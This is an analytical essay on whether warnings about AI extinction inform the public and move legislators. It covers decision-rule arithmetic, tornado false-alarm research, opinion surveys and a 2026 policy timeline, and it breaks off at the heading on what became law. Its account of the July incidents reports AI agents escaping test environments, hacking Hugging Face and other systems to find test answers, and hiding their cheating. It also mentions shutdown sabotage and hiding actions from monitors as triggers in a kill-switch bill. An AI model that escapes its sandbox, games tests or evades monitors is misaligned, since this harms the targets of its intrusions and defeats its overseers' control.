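Fear of one AI danger may make people more alert to others, rather than distract them. Someone who reads that AI companies can't control their models may start to wonder about the software that screens job applications. In Hoes and Gilardi's first study, people who had read about extinction rated AI as more capable of immediate harm. The effect was weaker and no longer significant in the third study, so it remains possible but unproven that one fear reinforces the other.

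The events of 2026 fit the view that talk of extinction reinforces concern about present harms better than the view that it distracts from them. Warnings of extinction were louder than ever that autumn, yet opposition to data centres, mostly over their demands on electricity, water and land, became one of the most bipartisan issues in the US midterm elections. Luccioni and LaCroix report that New York, San Francisco and Thailand had all temporarily halted data centre construction. This doesn't show that the warnings helped, because people can be angry about higher electricity bills without having read about superintelligence. But people who fear extinction can support the same halt as people worried about their water supply.

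The two groups differ more often over technical measures. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning a model's training data to remove bias and abusive language. This makes sense to someone worried about present harms, but may do nothing to prevent a more capable system from escaping control. A regulator with ten engineers would have to divide them between the two problems. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that talk of smaller harms has taken attention that should have gone to the largest one.

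## The case for warning the public

A warning can be worth giving even if it raises money for an AI company and uses up legislators' time. People who defend the warnings argue that developers know things about their systems that nobody else knows, and that the harm could be enormous. In their view, the people who would be harmed never agreed to the risk and have a right to decide whether to accept it, and developers who kept quiet would be making that decision for everyone else.

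Even Sacks accepts that the developers know more. "I don't see what you see in the lab," he wrote in a September 2026 post, quoted in The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Much of what the public knows about models breaking out of test environments that summer comes from announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies also said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring. But someone who knows a model better than anyone else can still be bad at forecasting how its successors will affect the world.

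Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, which is a personal estimate, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. If Hubinger has overestimated the chance a thousandfold, there are still 800,000 expected deaths.

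The right to decide doesn't depend on the danger being likely. A surgeon has to tell a patient about a one-in-a-thousand risk of death even when the operation is clearly worth it, because the patient is the one who would die. Coxon made a similar point when he called Anthropic's strategy a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should decide on in a company's internal chat, according to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*. Amodei wrote in September that "society must have a say in how this technology is used". However, a surgeon who exaggerates the risk also takes the decision away from the patient, so the same right is a reason not to exaggerate warnings about AGI.

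If the public believes the warnings, it may not leave the companies in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition. He concludes that people should take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

### What the tobacco and oil companies hid

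The best-known examples of corporate silence come from tobacco. On 29 January 1998, the heads of the top US tobacco companies appeared before a House committee, and several acknowledged under oath for the first time that nicotine is addictive or that smoking causes illnesses such as lung cancer. Tobacco executives had discovered the health risks four decades earlier, according to Nautilus' *The First Time Tobacco Executives Admitted Smoking Is Bad for You* (2026). Seven chief executives had previously testified that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. According to a passage in the Congressional Record on GovInfo, the Justice Department investigated whether this was perjury, and former smokers filed a lawsuit claiming that the companies had known the truth and never told them.

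Oil companies did much the same. Exxon's scientists told its managers in the late 1970s that burning fossil fuels would warm the climate, and the company later spent years publicly casting doubt on the science. In both industries, customers and legislators made decisions for decades with worse information than the sellers had.

The comparison with tobacco companies is a good argument against letting AI companies keep their test results secret, but the two cases differ in other ways. Tobacco companies hid evidence about people who were already dying, whereas nobody has died from superintelligence, and an AI company that warns of extinction is forecasting. A tobacco executive's admission that cigarettes cause cancer was easy to believe because it hurt his own sales, but an AI executive may gain from saying that his product is dangerous.

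A smoker who learned that smoking was dangerous could try to quit, but cancelling a subscription to Claude would not protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. People who hear the warning can protect themselves only through governments. This gives them a stronger claim to be told, but it makes the information less useful to each of them.

### When a warning is worth heeding

People who hear a warning have to decide whether to act before they know if it is true. A simple rule compares what they could expect to save with what acting would cost. A warning is worth heeding when

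p × e × L > C

Suppose the loss from a danger would be 50 times the cost of acting against it. If acting would avert the whole loss, people should act when the chance that the danger is real is above 1 in 50, or 2%. If acting would avert only a tenth of the loss, or 5 times the cost, they should act when that chance is above 1 in 5, or 20%.

So two people can agree about how likely the danger is and still disagree about whether to act, because one of them thinks the proposed law wouldn't work. In the invented example earlier, a warning raised the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 12% if it came from someone who sells AI, and to 47% if it came from a neutral speaker. If the threshold for acting is 20%, only the neutral speaker's warning gives her enough reason to act. If it is 2%, she should have acted before hearing either warning, because her estimate was already 10%.

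The rule gives strange results when the loss is extinction. If L is a million, C is 1 and e is 0.1, the threshold is 0.001%, so almost any frightening story would justify almost any precaution. But precautions can backfire. If a pause in the United States would let a less careful developer take the lead, e is negative, and a larger L makes the pause look worse. When the possible loss is that large, people need to think harder about whether a proposal would raise or lower the risk than about whether p is 1% or 10%.

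### What false alarms cost

If people act on a warning and nothing happens, they may ignore the next one. Call the cost of this lost credibility K. It arises only when the danger is not real, which has a probability of 1 − p, so the rule becomes

p × e × L > C + (1 − p) × K

and people should act when p is above (C + K) ÷ (e × L + K).

For example, suppose another danger is certain to follow and would cause a loss of 50, which people could avert entirely by heeding the next warning. If one false alarm makes them 2 percentage points less likely to heed that warning, K is 0.02 × 50, or 1. If the false alarm makes them 10 points less likely, K is 5.

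| Cost of lost credibility | Threshold if acting averts the whole loss | Threshold if acting averts a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 2% | 20% |
| K = 1 | 3.9% | 33% |
| K = 5 | 10.9% | 60% |

Researchers have studied whether false alarms make people less likely to respond to tornado warnings, because about three quarters of those in the United States are false. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) interviewed 804 people by telephone, within about a month of 17 weather events, about what they had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false. The results imply that the odds of someone taking any protective action were about 18% lower when this share was ten percentage points higher.

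Oddly, these respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were. About 65% rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, and these ratings did not predict their behavior. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result, and only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that expected tornado deaths were 12% to 29% higher in areas where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), which drew on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, found that a county's actual record of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

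False alarms had a moderate effect on trust and compliance in a controlled experiment described in Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible frost, and some received advice from a computer. They trusted the advice less and were less likely to follow it when it contained 38 false alarms instead of 29.

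So K is probably above zero, but nobody has measured it for AI. It could be larger than for tornadoes. People in Oklahoma see tornadoes often enough to know that forecasters are sometimes right, whereas nobody would survive to learn that an extinction warning was correct. A warning about "the end of the decade" also stays open for years, while a tornado warning expires within hours. If governments act on the AI warning and nothing happens, people won't know whether the action prevented a disaster or the warning was a false alarm.

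They can judge shorter forecasts by the same people, though. Early in 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. This proved largely true at Anthropic, but the figure at most other businesses was about 20% to 40%, according to Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026).

### Objections

#### AI as a normal technology

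Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did, and would dispute nearly every term in the rule. They think a runaway superintelligence is unlikely, so p is small. They also think drastic measures, such as restricting who may build powerful models, would concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope when something goes wrong, so C is large and e may be negative. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences and incident reporting.

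Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will spread gradually works better for some dangers than for others. Employers may well take decades to reorganise their work around AI, which would slow job losses. But a model can break into another company's computers whether or not that company has adopted it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that ordinary cybersecurity is the right defence, and so far the damage from such incidents has been small.

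They make a stronger point when they say that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of extinction. The surveys described earlier collected guesses, and putting a guess into a formula doesn't make it more accurate. But people who decide to do nothing also rely on a guess. In the example, anyone who refuses a precaution that would avert the whole loss is assuming that p is below 2%. Outside inspections and incident reports are cheap enough to be worthwhile across a wide range of guesses, and they would also help show who is right.

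#### "If you can't control it, then don't do it"

In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks complained that AI companies are making the public afraid that they are doing a bad job. He said they should either explain how they will make their products safe or let someone else take over. The Tribune's longer extract shows that he thinks the risks "can be managed" and wants development to continue safely.

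Sacks is right that a warning doesn't relieve a company of its own responsibility. If a chemical plant has a leaking valve, its managers should fix it, but they should also warn the neighbours while they look for a solution. But Anthropic's departure wouldn't solve the problem if other companies kept building the same thing. Anthropic makes this argument about its competitors, and Sacks makes it about China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*.

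#### Warning and building anyway

Some people, including some who are more worried about AI than Amodei is, conclude from a company's behaviour that it doesn't fully believe its own warning. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi complains that Amodei, in his January essay, tells readers that AI might kill everyone but warns them against speaking too plainly or asking for too much.

Amodei's fullest reply is in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, and that Anthropic lowers the total risk by developing safety methods and pressing others to copy them. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits. He believes companies can build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He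 says Anthropic has more influence when it leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field.

The decision rule shows how someone could believe the warning and keep building. Suppose p is 10%, L is 50 and C is 1. If Anthropic stopped alone, it might avert only 2% of the loss. Its expected saving would be 0.1 × 0.02 × 50, or 0.1, less than the cost. If governments made every developer slow down and this averted half the loss, the saving would be 0.1 × 0.5 × 50, or 2.5, well above the cost. So a company can sensibly refuse to stop alone and still ask the government to restrain everyone.

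But Anthropic chooses the value of e in this calculation, and it earns money if the value is low. It also counts its own lost revenue in C, though that revenue matters much less to the public. And its promise to stop is hard to check unless it says in advance what evidence would change its mind. Hubinger admitted the lack of a plan for aligning superintelligence, but Anthropic apparently doesn't consider that reason enough to stop.

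### Whether warnings inform people or only move them

The argument that people should be warned because they have a right to decide depends on warnings leaving them better informed. Most research measures other effects, such as whether warnings make people more worried or more willing to sign a petition.

#### A test of 18 messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages about AI would make people take political action. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 people in the United States, using three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

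Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, ranking last or second to last in most groups, though fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to care about dangers they can't connect to their own lives, but acknowledge they did not test these explanations.

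This method can only rank messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all six would persuade people to act. Participants said which messages they found compelling, but the survey didn't check whether they later signed or wrote anything. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's score, as happened with mental health. The survey also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation and the September calls for a slowdown. Those events may have made extinction seem less remote.

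The people who ran the test want the public to mobilise. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they write that they were among the people moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children, then using that support to pass laws, such as testing requirements, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. This might work, and people do care about their jobs. But a campaign that chooses its message for its effect can leave voters unaware of what its organisers fear most, which is hard to reconcile with voters' right to decide about it.

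#### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who heard the extinction argument at length. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

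The survey adapted the AI Impacts question about extinction by adding the assumption that companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, but this overstates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 gave the same answer.

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
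|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their views most, which could mean that they were learning something or that they had never heard the counterarguments. People also became more confident in their estimates, but the survey didn't test whether they understood the subject any better.

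The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and almost all of them agreed before it began that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Some may have felt they ought to give higher answers afterwards. There was no comparison group, such as an audience that heard Narayanan instead. Soares and Kestin wrote the study themselves. Soares has a book to sell and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence.

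So a long, serious discussion can change the minds of some people who come to hear it, but talking about extinction is a poor way to persuade everyone else. Neither study shows that warnings help people judge the danger more accurately. Researchers could test this by asking participants about their fears and about facts, such as what the models did at Hugging Face and what remains unknown.

### What would make a warning more useful

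A warning helps people estimate p if it comes with evidence they can examine. Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for alarm: the break-in at Hugging Face, which outsiders have been able to investigate, and the claim that AI is rapidly speeding up AI research, for which the public has to rely much more on Anthropic. Evidence is also more convincing if the search for it could have come out the other way. Lawfare quotes Amodei as saying that an honest search for evidence must be one that "could also turn up evidence of a lack of danger".

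Stating a probability also helps. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports two experiments in which people understood tornado warnings better, and trusted them more, when the warnings gave the likelihood of a tornado. Hubinger's "more than 10% within the next decade" is more useful than "AI could kill us all", which is true whether the chance is 90% or one in a million. Since nobody can score a single forecast of extinction, people who give one should also make predictions that can be checked within a year or so.

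Outside checks matter because companies select what they publish. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators with the same access as employees could report what the company left out, as long as the company can't dismiss them for it.

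Finally, a warning should include a specific proposal, because people can't judge e or C without knowing what is being proposed. The one-sentence extinction statement of 2023 called only for governments to treat the risk as a priority. Coxon said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which is clearer but very expensive. In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. A voter could tell her representative that she thinks the inspections are worth having at a 2% chance of disaster, but the speed limits only at 20%.

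## How warnings reach legislatures and governments

A representative who hears from a worried voter can mention AI in a speech, ask her committee to hold a hearing, sponsor a bill, or help to pass a law that companies have to obey. Her response can take anywhere from a few minutes for a mention in a speech to years for a law. In 2026 people could reasonably complain that AGI had taken over Congress, usually meaning that members talked about it a lot, or that Congress had ignored it, usually meaning that no law had passed.

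### How an issue gets onto the agenda

Agenda-setting is the process by which politicians come to treat some issues, but not others, as needing a decision. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), after interviewing people in and around the US government. He described three mostly independent streams. In the problem stream, politicians learn that something is wrong, often from statistics or a sudden event such as a plane crash. In the policy stream, specialists write proposals, sometimes years before anyone asks for them. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure groups change what can pass. A new law becomes likely when all three streams come together. Kingdon called this a policy window, and such windows tend to close quickly.

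A warning about AGI enters the problem stream, but even a senator who fully believes it still needs a bill to vote for and enough colleagues to pass it. People who already have a bill ready may have been waiting for a problem that would win it support.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones showed in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that political attention moves in bursts. For years a few specialists handle an issue and policy hardly changes. Then outsiders notice it and policy changes a lot at once, partly because Congress can only concentrate on a few things at a time. Since pressure may have been building for months, the size of a reaction doesn't reliably show how much the latest warning added. In later work they argued that political institutions add friction, which increases at each stage of the policy process. A member of Congress can post about AI on her own, but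 a federal law needs majorities in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so discussion can grow substantially without any change in the law.

### What researchers have counted

Several studies describe how politicians talk about AI, though none of them measures the effect of a warning directly.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one witnesses, including Altman, Amodei and Bengio, gave about 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted short passages into themes and found three that industry witnesses often raised and senators then repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies are defending American values.

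The senators heard warnings too, and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. But he told the experts who wanted a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach argues that Blumenthal didn't consider limits on AI because he believed it was inevitable. He may also have just been making a sound forecast of what his colleagues would do.

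Leach did the coding alone. She quotes examples of each theme but doesn't count them, so her study can't show how much of the 15 hours dealt with extinction. She writes that the industry supplied 10 of 16 participants, but she lists 21 witnesses.

*What Washington Says About AGI* is a cheaper and broader attempt. It used Claude, at a cost of a few hundred dollars, to search for public statements on AI by every member of Congress, then used GPT-4o to score how seriously each member took AGI and how much they worried about existential risk. Only about 20 members, or under 4% of Congress, took AGI seriously in public, and about a third of those cared mainly about losing a race to China. Claude found no substantial statement on AI from another 151 members. The 20 or so included members of both parties, but most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats.

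The author calls the scores noisy and checked only a sample of them. Members can also have views that they never express or that Claude failed to find. One commenter who works in politics said that members can express concern about something and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The author searched with a version of Claude from September 2025, so the survey probably predates the events of the following summer and is useful as a rough picture of Congress before them.

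The largest count comes from Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*. They collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments, given between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keyword lists in many languages to find speeches that might be about AI, then had a language model pick out those that dealt with work. The model's choices matched a human's on 97.8% of 538 speeches. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the first two by multiplication and subtraction.

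| | 2023 | January–April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 1.06% | 1.70% |
| Share of AI speeches that dealt with work | 18.0% | 33.8% |
| Speeches on AI and work, as a share of all speeches | 0.19% | 0.57% |
| Other AI speeches, as a share of all speeches | 0.87% | 1.13% |

AI's share of parliamentary speech grew by more than half, but about 60% of the growth came from speeches about work. The other 40% came from all other topics, including deepfakes, defence and extinction. So extinction can't have taken up much of these parliaments' debates in the three years after the pause letter. The data end in April 2026, so they don't cover that autumn.

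Chueri and Törnberg also classified the responses to AI's effects on work that speakers proposed. Of these, 55.2% involved investing in AI or helping people adopt it, and only 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it. Training made up most of the rest. Radical-left parties were the main exception, describing AI as a threat to work in about nine out of ten speeches that took a clear view. Speakers from governing parties favoured adoption more than opposition speakers did. These speeches were about jobs, and politicians may respond differently to warnings about extinction, but more talk about powerful AI doesn't have to lead to more demand for regulation.

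*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) asks whether stories about AI's future limit what governments are willing to consider. It compares one text from each of three camps: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster; and DAIR, which concentrates on present harms. It finds that all three texts present the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt the remedy on offer, which is a global off switch, free markets and grassroots resistance, respectively.

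Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in manifestos and in policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, singled out models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as if computing power were a measure of danger. But officials may have chosen that threshold because a company can count operations before it trains a model, whereas nobody can yet measure danger that early. A resemblance between a manifesto and a rule doesn't show that the manifesto influenced the rule. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that nobody knows how these ideas reach policymakers and suggest interviewing the people involved.

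### What voters told pollsters

A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17–20 September 2026 found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down, according to The Standard's *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion*. The poll came just after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown, but without answers to the same questions from June, we can't tell how much either event changed public opinion.

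In one exit poll from the midterm elections on 3 November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. Because the poll asked about AI and data centres together, new members of Congress can't tell from it whether their voters want protection from superintelligence or from higher electricity bills. The ballot measures suggest that many voters were concerned about electricity bills.

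### The warnings of 2023

The first wave of warnings also coincided with the release of a new model. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the pause letter. The extinction statement followed on 30 May, and on 7 June the British government announced that it would host a global summit on AI safety. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain also set up an institute to test frontier models, and President Biden signed his executive order.

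At that time no AI agent was publicly known to have escaped from a test and attacked another company, so governments can respond to warnings and impressive products without waiting for an accident. The warnings were not the only cause, though. ChatGPT had made AI famous months earlier, and in April, five weeks before the extinction statement, the British government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models. The outcomes were also fairly mild. The declaration did not require companies to do anything, and the reporting duties in Biden's order lasted little more than a year.

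### The events of 2026

#### Spring

Members of Congress from both parties were discussing catastrophe before the summer's incidents. Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a roundtable that a House Oversight subcommittee held on 16 April. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Other members asked about fake pornography, government data and AI's energy use. Many were worried about Mythos, a model Anthropic had just declared too dangerous for general release. That announcement was both a warning and news of a new ability, so it is impossible to say which alarmed them.

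In June, President Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of the most advanced models before their release, according to Eastern Eye's *US lawmakers want the power to pull the plug*.

#### The July incidents

In mid-July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI said the attackers were its own agents. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents could hack when they escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the test answers. More than a thousand agents took part and tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*.

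Anthropic, Google and Meta then checked their own systems and found that their agents had also broken out of test environments, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. By late September, Reuters had counted more than 15 incidents involving OpenAI that had come to light in two months, including one in which agents broke into an Australian government health data portal.

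On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in an emergency. A company that ignored the order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

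Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists what could trigger an order: an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage without anyone intending it. The government would normally start with a milder step, such as cutting the system's computing power.

Two days is very little time to write a bill this detailed, so Lieu's staff had probably prepared most of it earlier. Both sponsors were already among the 20 or so members who took AGI seriously. The break-in at Hugging Face therefore doesn't seem to have changed their minds, but it gave them a good moment to act, much as Kingdon would have predicted. By Anadolu's account, the bill covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not yet been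 released, so the bill might not have covered it.

#### Sanders's proposed ban

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Coxon resigned five days later, so his resignation can't have prompted the announcement.

Sanders gave two reasons: the attack on Hugging Face and AI company leaders' own admission that they were losing control. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day of the announcement. The companies' warnings had at least given an opponent an argument for outlawing their main project, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the warnings were good for business.

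Sanders had already released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. A few months later he proposed a moratorium on new data centres, as Chueri and Törnberg mention. He and Representative Greg Casar introduced the superintelligence bill later in September. The bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

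#### The response to Coxon

Within three days of Coxon's resignation on 8 September, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes members "frantically seeking answers". One Republican wanted a special session on AI, and a Democratic senator proposed a bipartisan select committee.

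The reaction was broader than the reaction to earlier employee warnings and drew in members who rarely took part in debates about AI, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The earlier survey of Congress supports this. Several members who spoke up that week, such as Sanders, Lieu, Moran and Chris Murphy, were already on its list of those who took AGI seriously, but Ted Cruz, Patty Murray, Mark Kelly and Anna Paulina Luna, who also spoke up, were not. Getting such members to speak is the clearest effect that can plausibly be attributed to Coxon, although the election eight weeks away may also have prompted them.

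The message was familiar to some members. Lieu called Coxon's post "exhibit number 739" for passing the Kill Switch Act, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. Cruz found the post "highly concerning", but recalled that Elon Musk had told him the year before that AI had a 10–20% chance of destroying humanity. By September 2026, however, a huge audience had read a similar warning overnight, and AI agents had recently broken out of their tests.

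Some accounts give Coxon too much credit. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) claims that his post united three senators with very different views behind one bill. Cruz said that week that he was working on a bill with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been working on the bill "for quite a while".

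Dates alone can also mislead in California's case. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Governor Newsom signed a law that sets rules for independent auditors of AI products. The state's legislature had to pass its bills by the end of August, so the resignation can't have been the reason it passed this one.

Congressional leaders did little. The House had only four working days left before the election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned to use some of that time for a bill on data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that people who make extreme predictions usually lose credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI.

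Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until members had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). On 16 September a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Public Citizen asked the Senate for binding standards and independent audits. In a letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition based its request on the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers "taken together".

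The same day, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the election had essentially gone. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* notes that the senators then left Washington without advancing a comprehensive package. By then many members of Congress believed there was a problem, and several bills addressed it, but the bills lacked the political support to pass. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) pointed to the lack of consensus and to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

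#### The White House meeting

On 29 September the heads of the largest technology companies met Trump at the White House and signed an accord on AI safety. They agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and reviews by their boards. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reported that he had promised earlier that day never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

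According to The Standard, the companies promised in the accord to work to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. That suggests the incidents influenced the accord more than the talk of extinction did. But companies and a president who dislike regulation would also have chosen to address the smaller of the two problems if they had to promise something.

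#### Paris and the United Nations

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China had both signed the Bletchley declaration three years earlier, but did not sign this one. Warnings had become much louder in that time, yet the two countries with the most advanced AI were less willing to sign a joint statement.

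On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, had asked for "cast-iron guarantees" of safety in the week that Coxon resigned (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development*, 2026). Both appeals followed so many incidents, warnings and new models that it is almost impossible to tell from their timing which of these mattered most.

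### How researchers could separate the causes

Dates can rule out some explanations. Coxon did not cause the Kill Switch Act, Sanders's announcement or Thune's bill, because they all came first. To estimate how much each kind of event did contribute, a researcher could count how often members of Congress mention losing control of AI each week and fit an equation such as

mentions = a + b₁ × incidents + b₂ × warnings + b₃ × new models + noise

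Here a is the usual number of mentions, and each b is how much one kind of event adds. The method works only if the events happen at different times, but in September 2026 they came close together. OpenAI released Astra on the 3rd, Coxon resigned on the 8th and Amodei called for a slowdown on the 12th. For some weeks after 21 July, the incidents were the only events of these kinds, but Congress spends most of August in recess, when members have fewer occasions to speak.

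The equation also assumes that the effects can be added together. In a hypothetical legislature, members normally mention the subject 50 times a week. An incident or a warning alone would raise this to 100, but a warning that follows an incident would raise it to 600. The two separate effects account for only 100 of the 550 extra mentions. The other 450 occur because the incident made the warning believable, or because the warning explained why the incident mattered, and there is no correct way to divide them between the incident and the warning.

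Better data would still help. The survey of Congress cost about $300, so someone could collect dated statements for every week of 2026, record which event each member cited, and have people check a large sample. Drafts of the bills would show which provisions existed before July. Interviews with congressional staff could reveal who revived a proposal and why, although people often remember their reasons as simpler than they were.

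Australia and New Zealand offer a cleaner comparison. Coxon's posts reached both countries at the same time, but OpenAI's agents had broken into Australian government websites, and nobody has reported a similar break-in in New Zealand. If Australian politicians began to talk about AI much more than New Zealand's did after the Australian government disclosed the breaches, the breaches would be the likely reason. Chueri and Törnberg's collection already includes both parliaments, so they would only need to extend it past April and count speeches about losing control.

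### What became law

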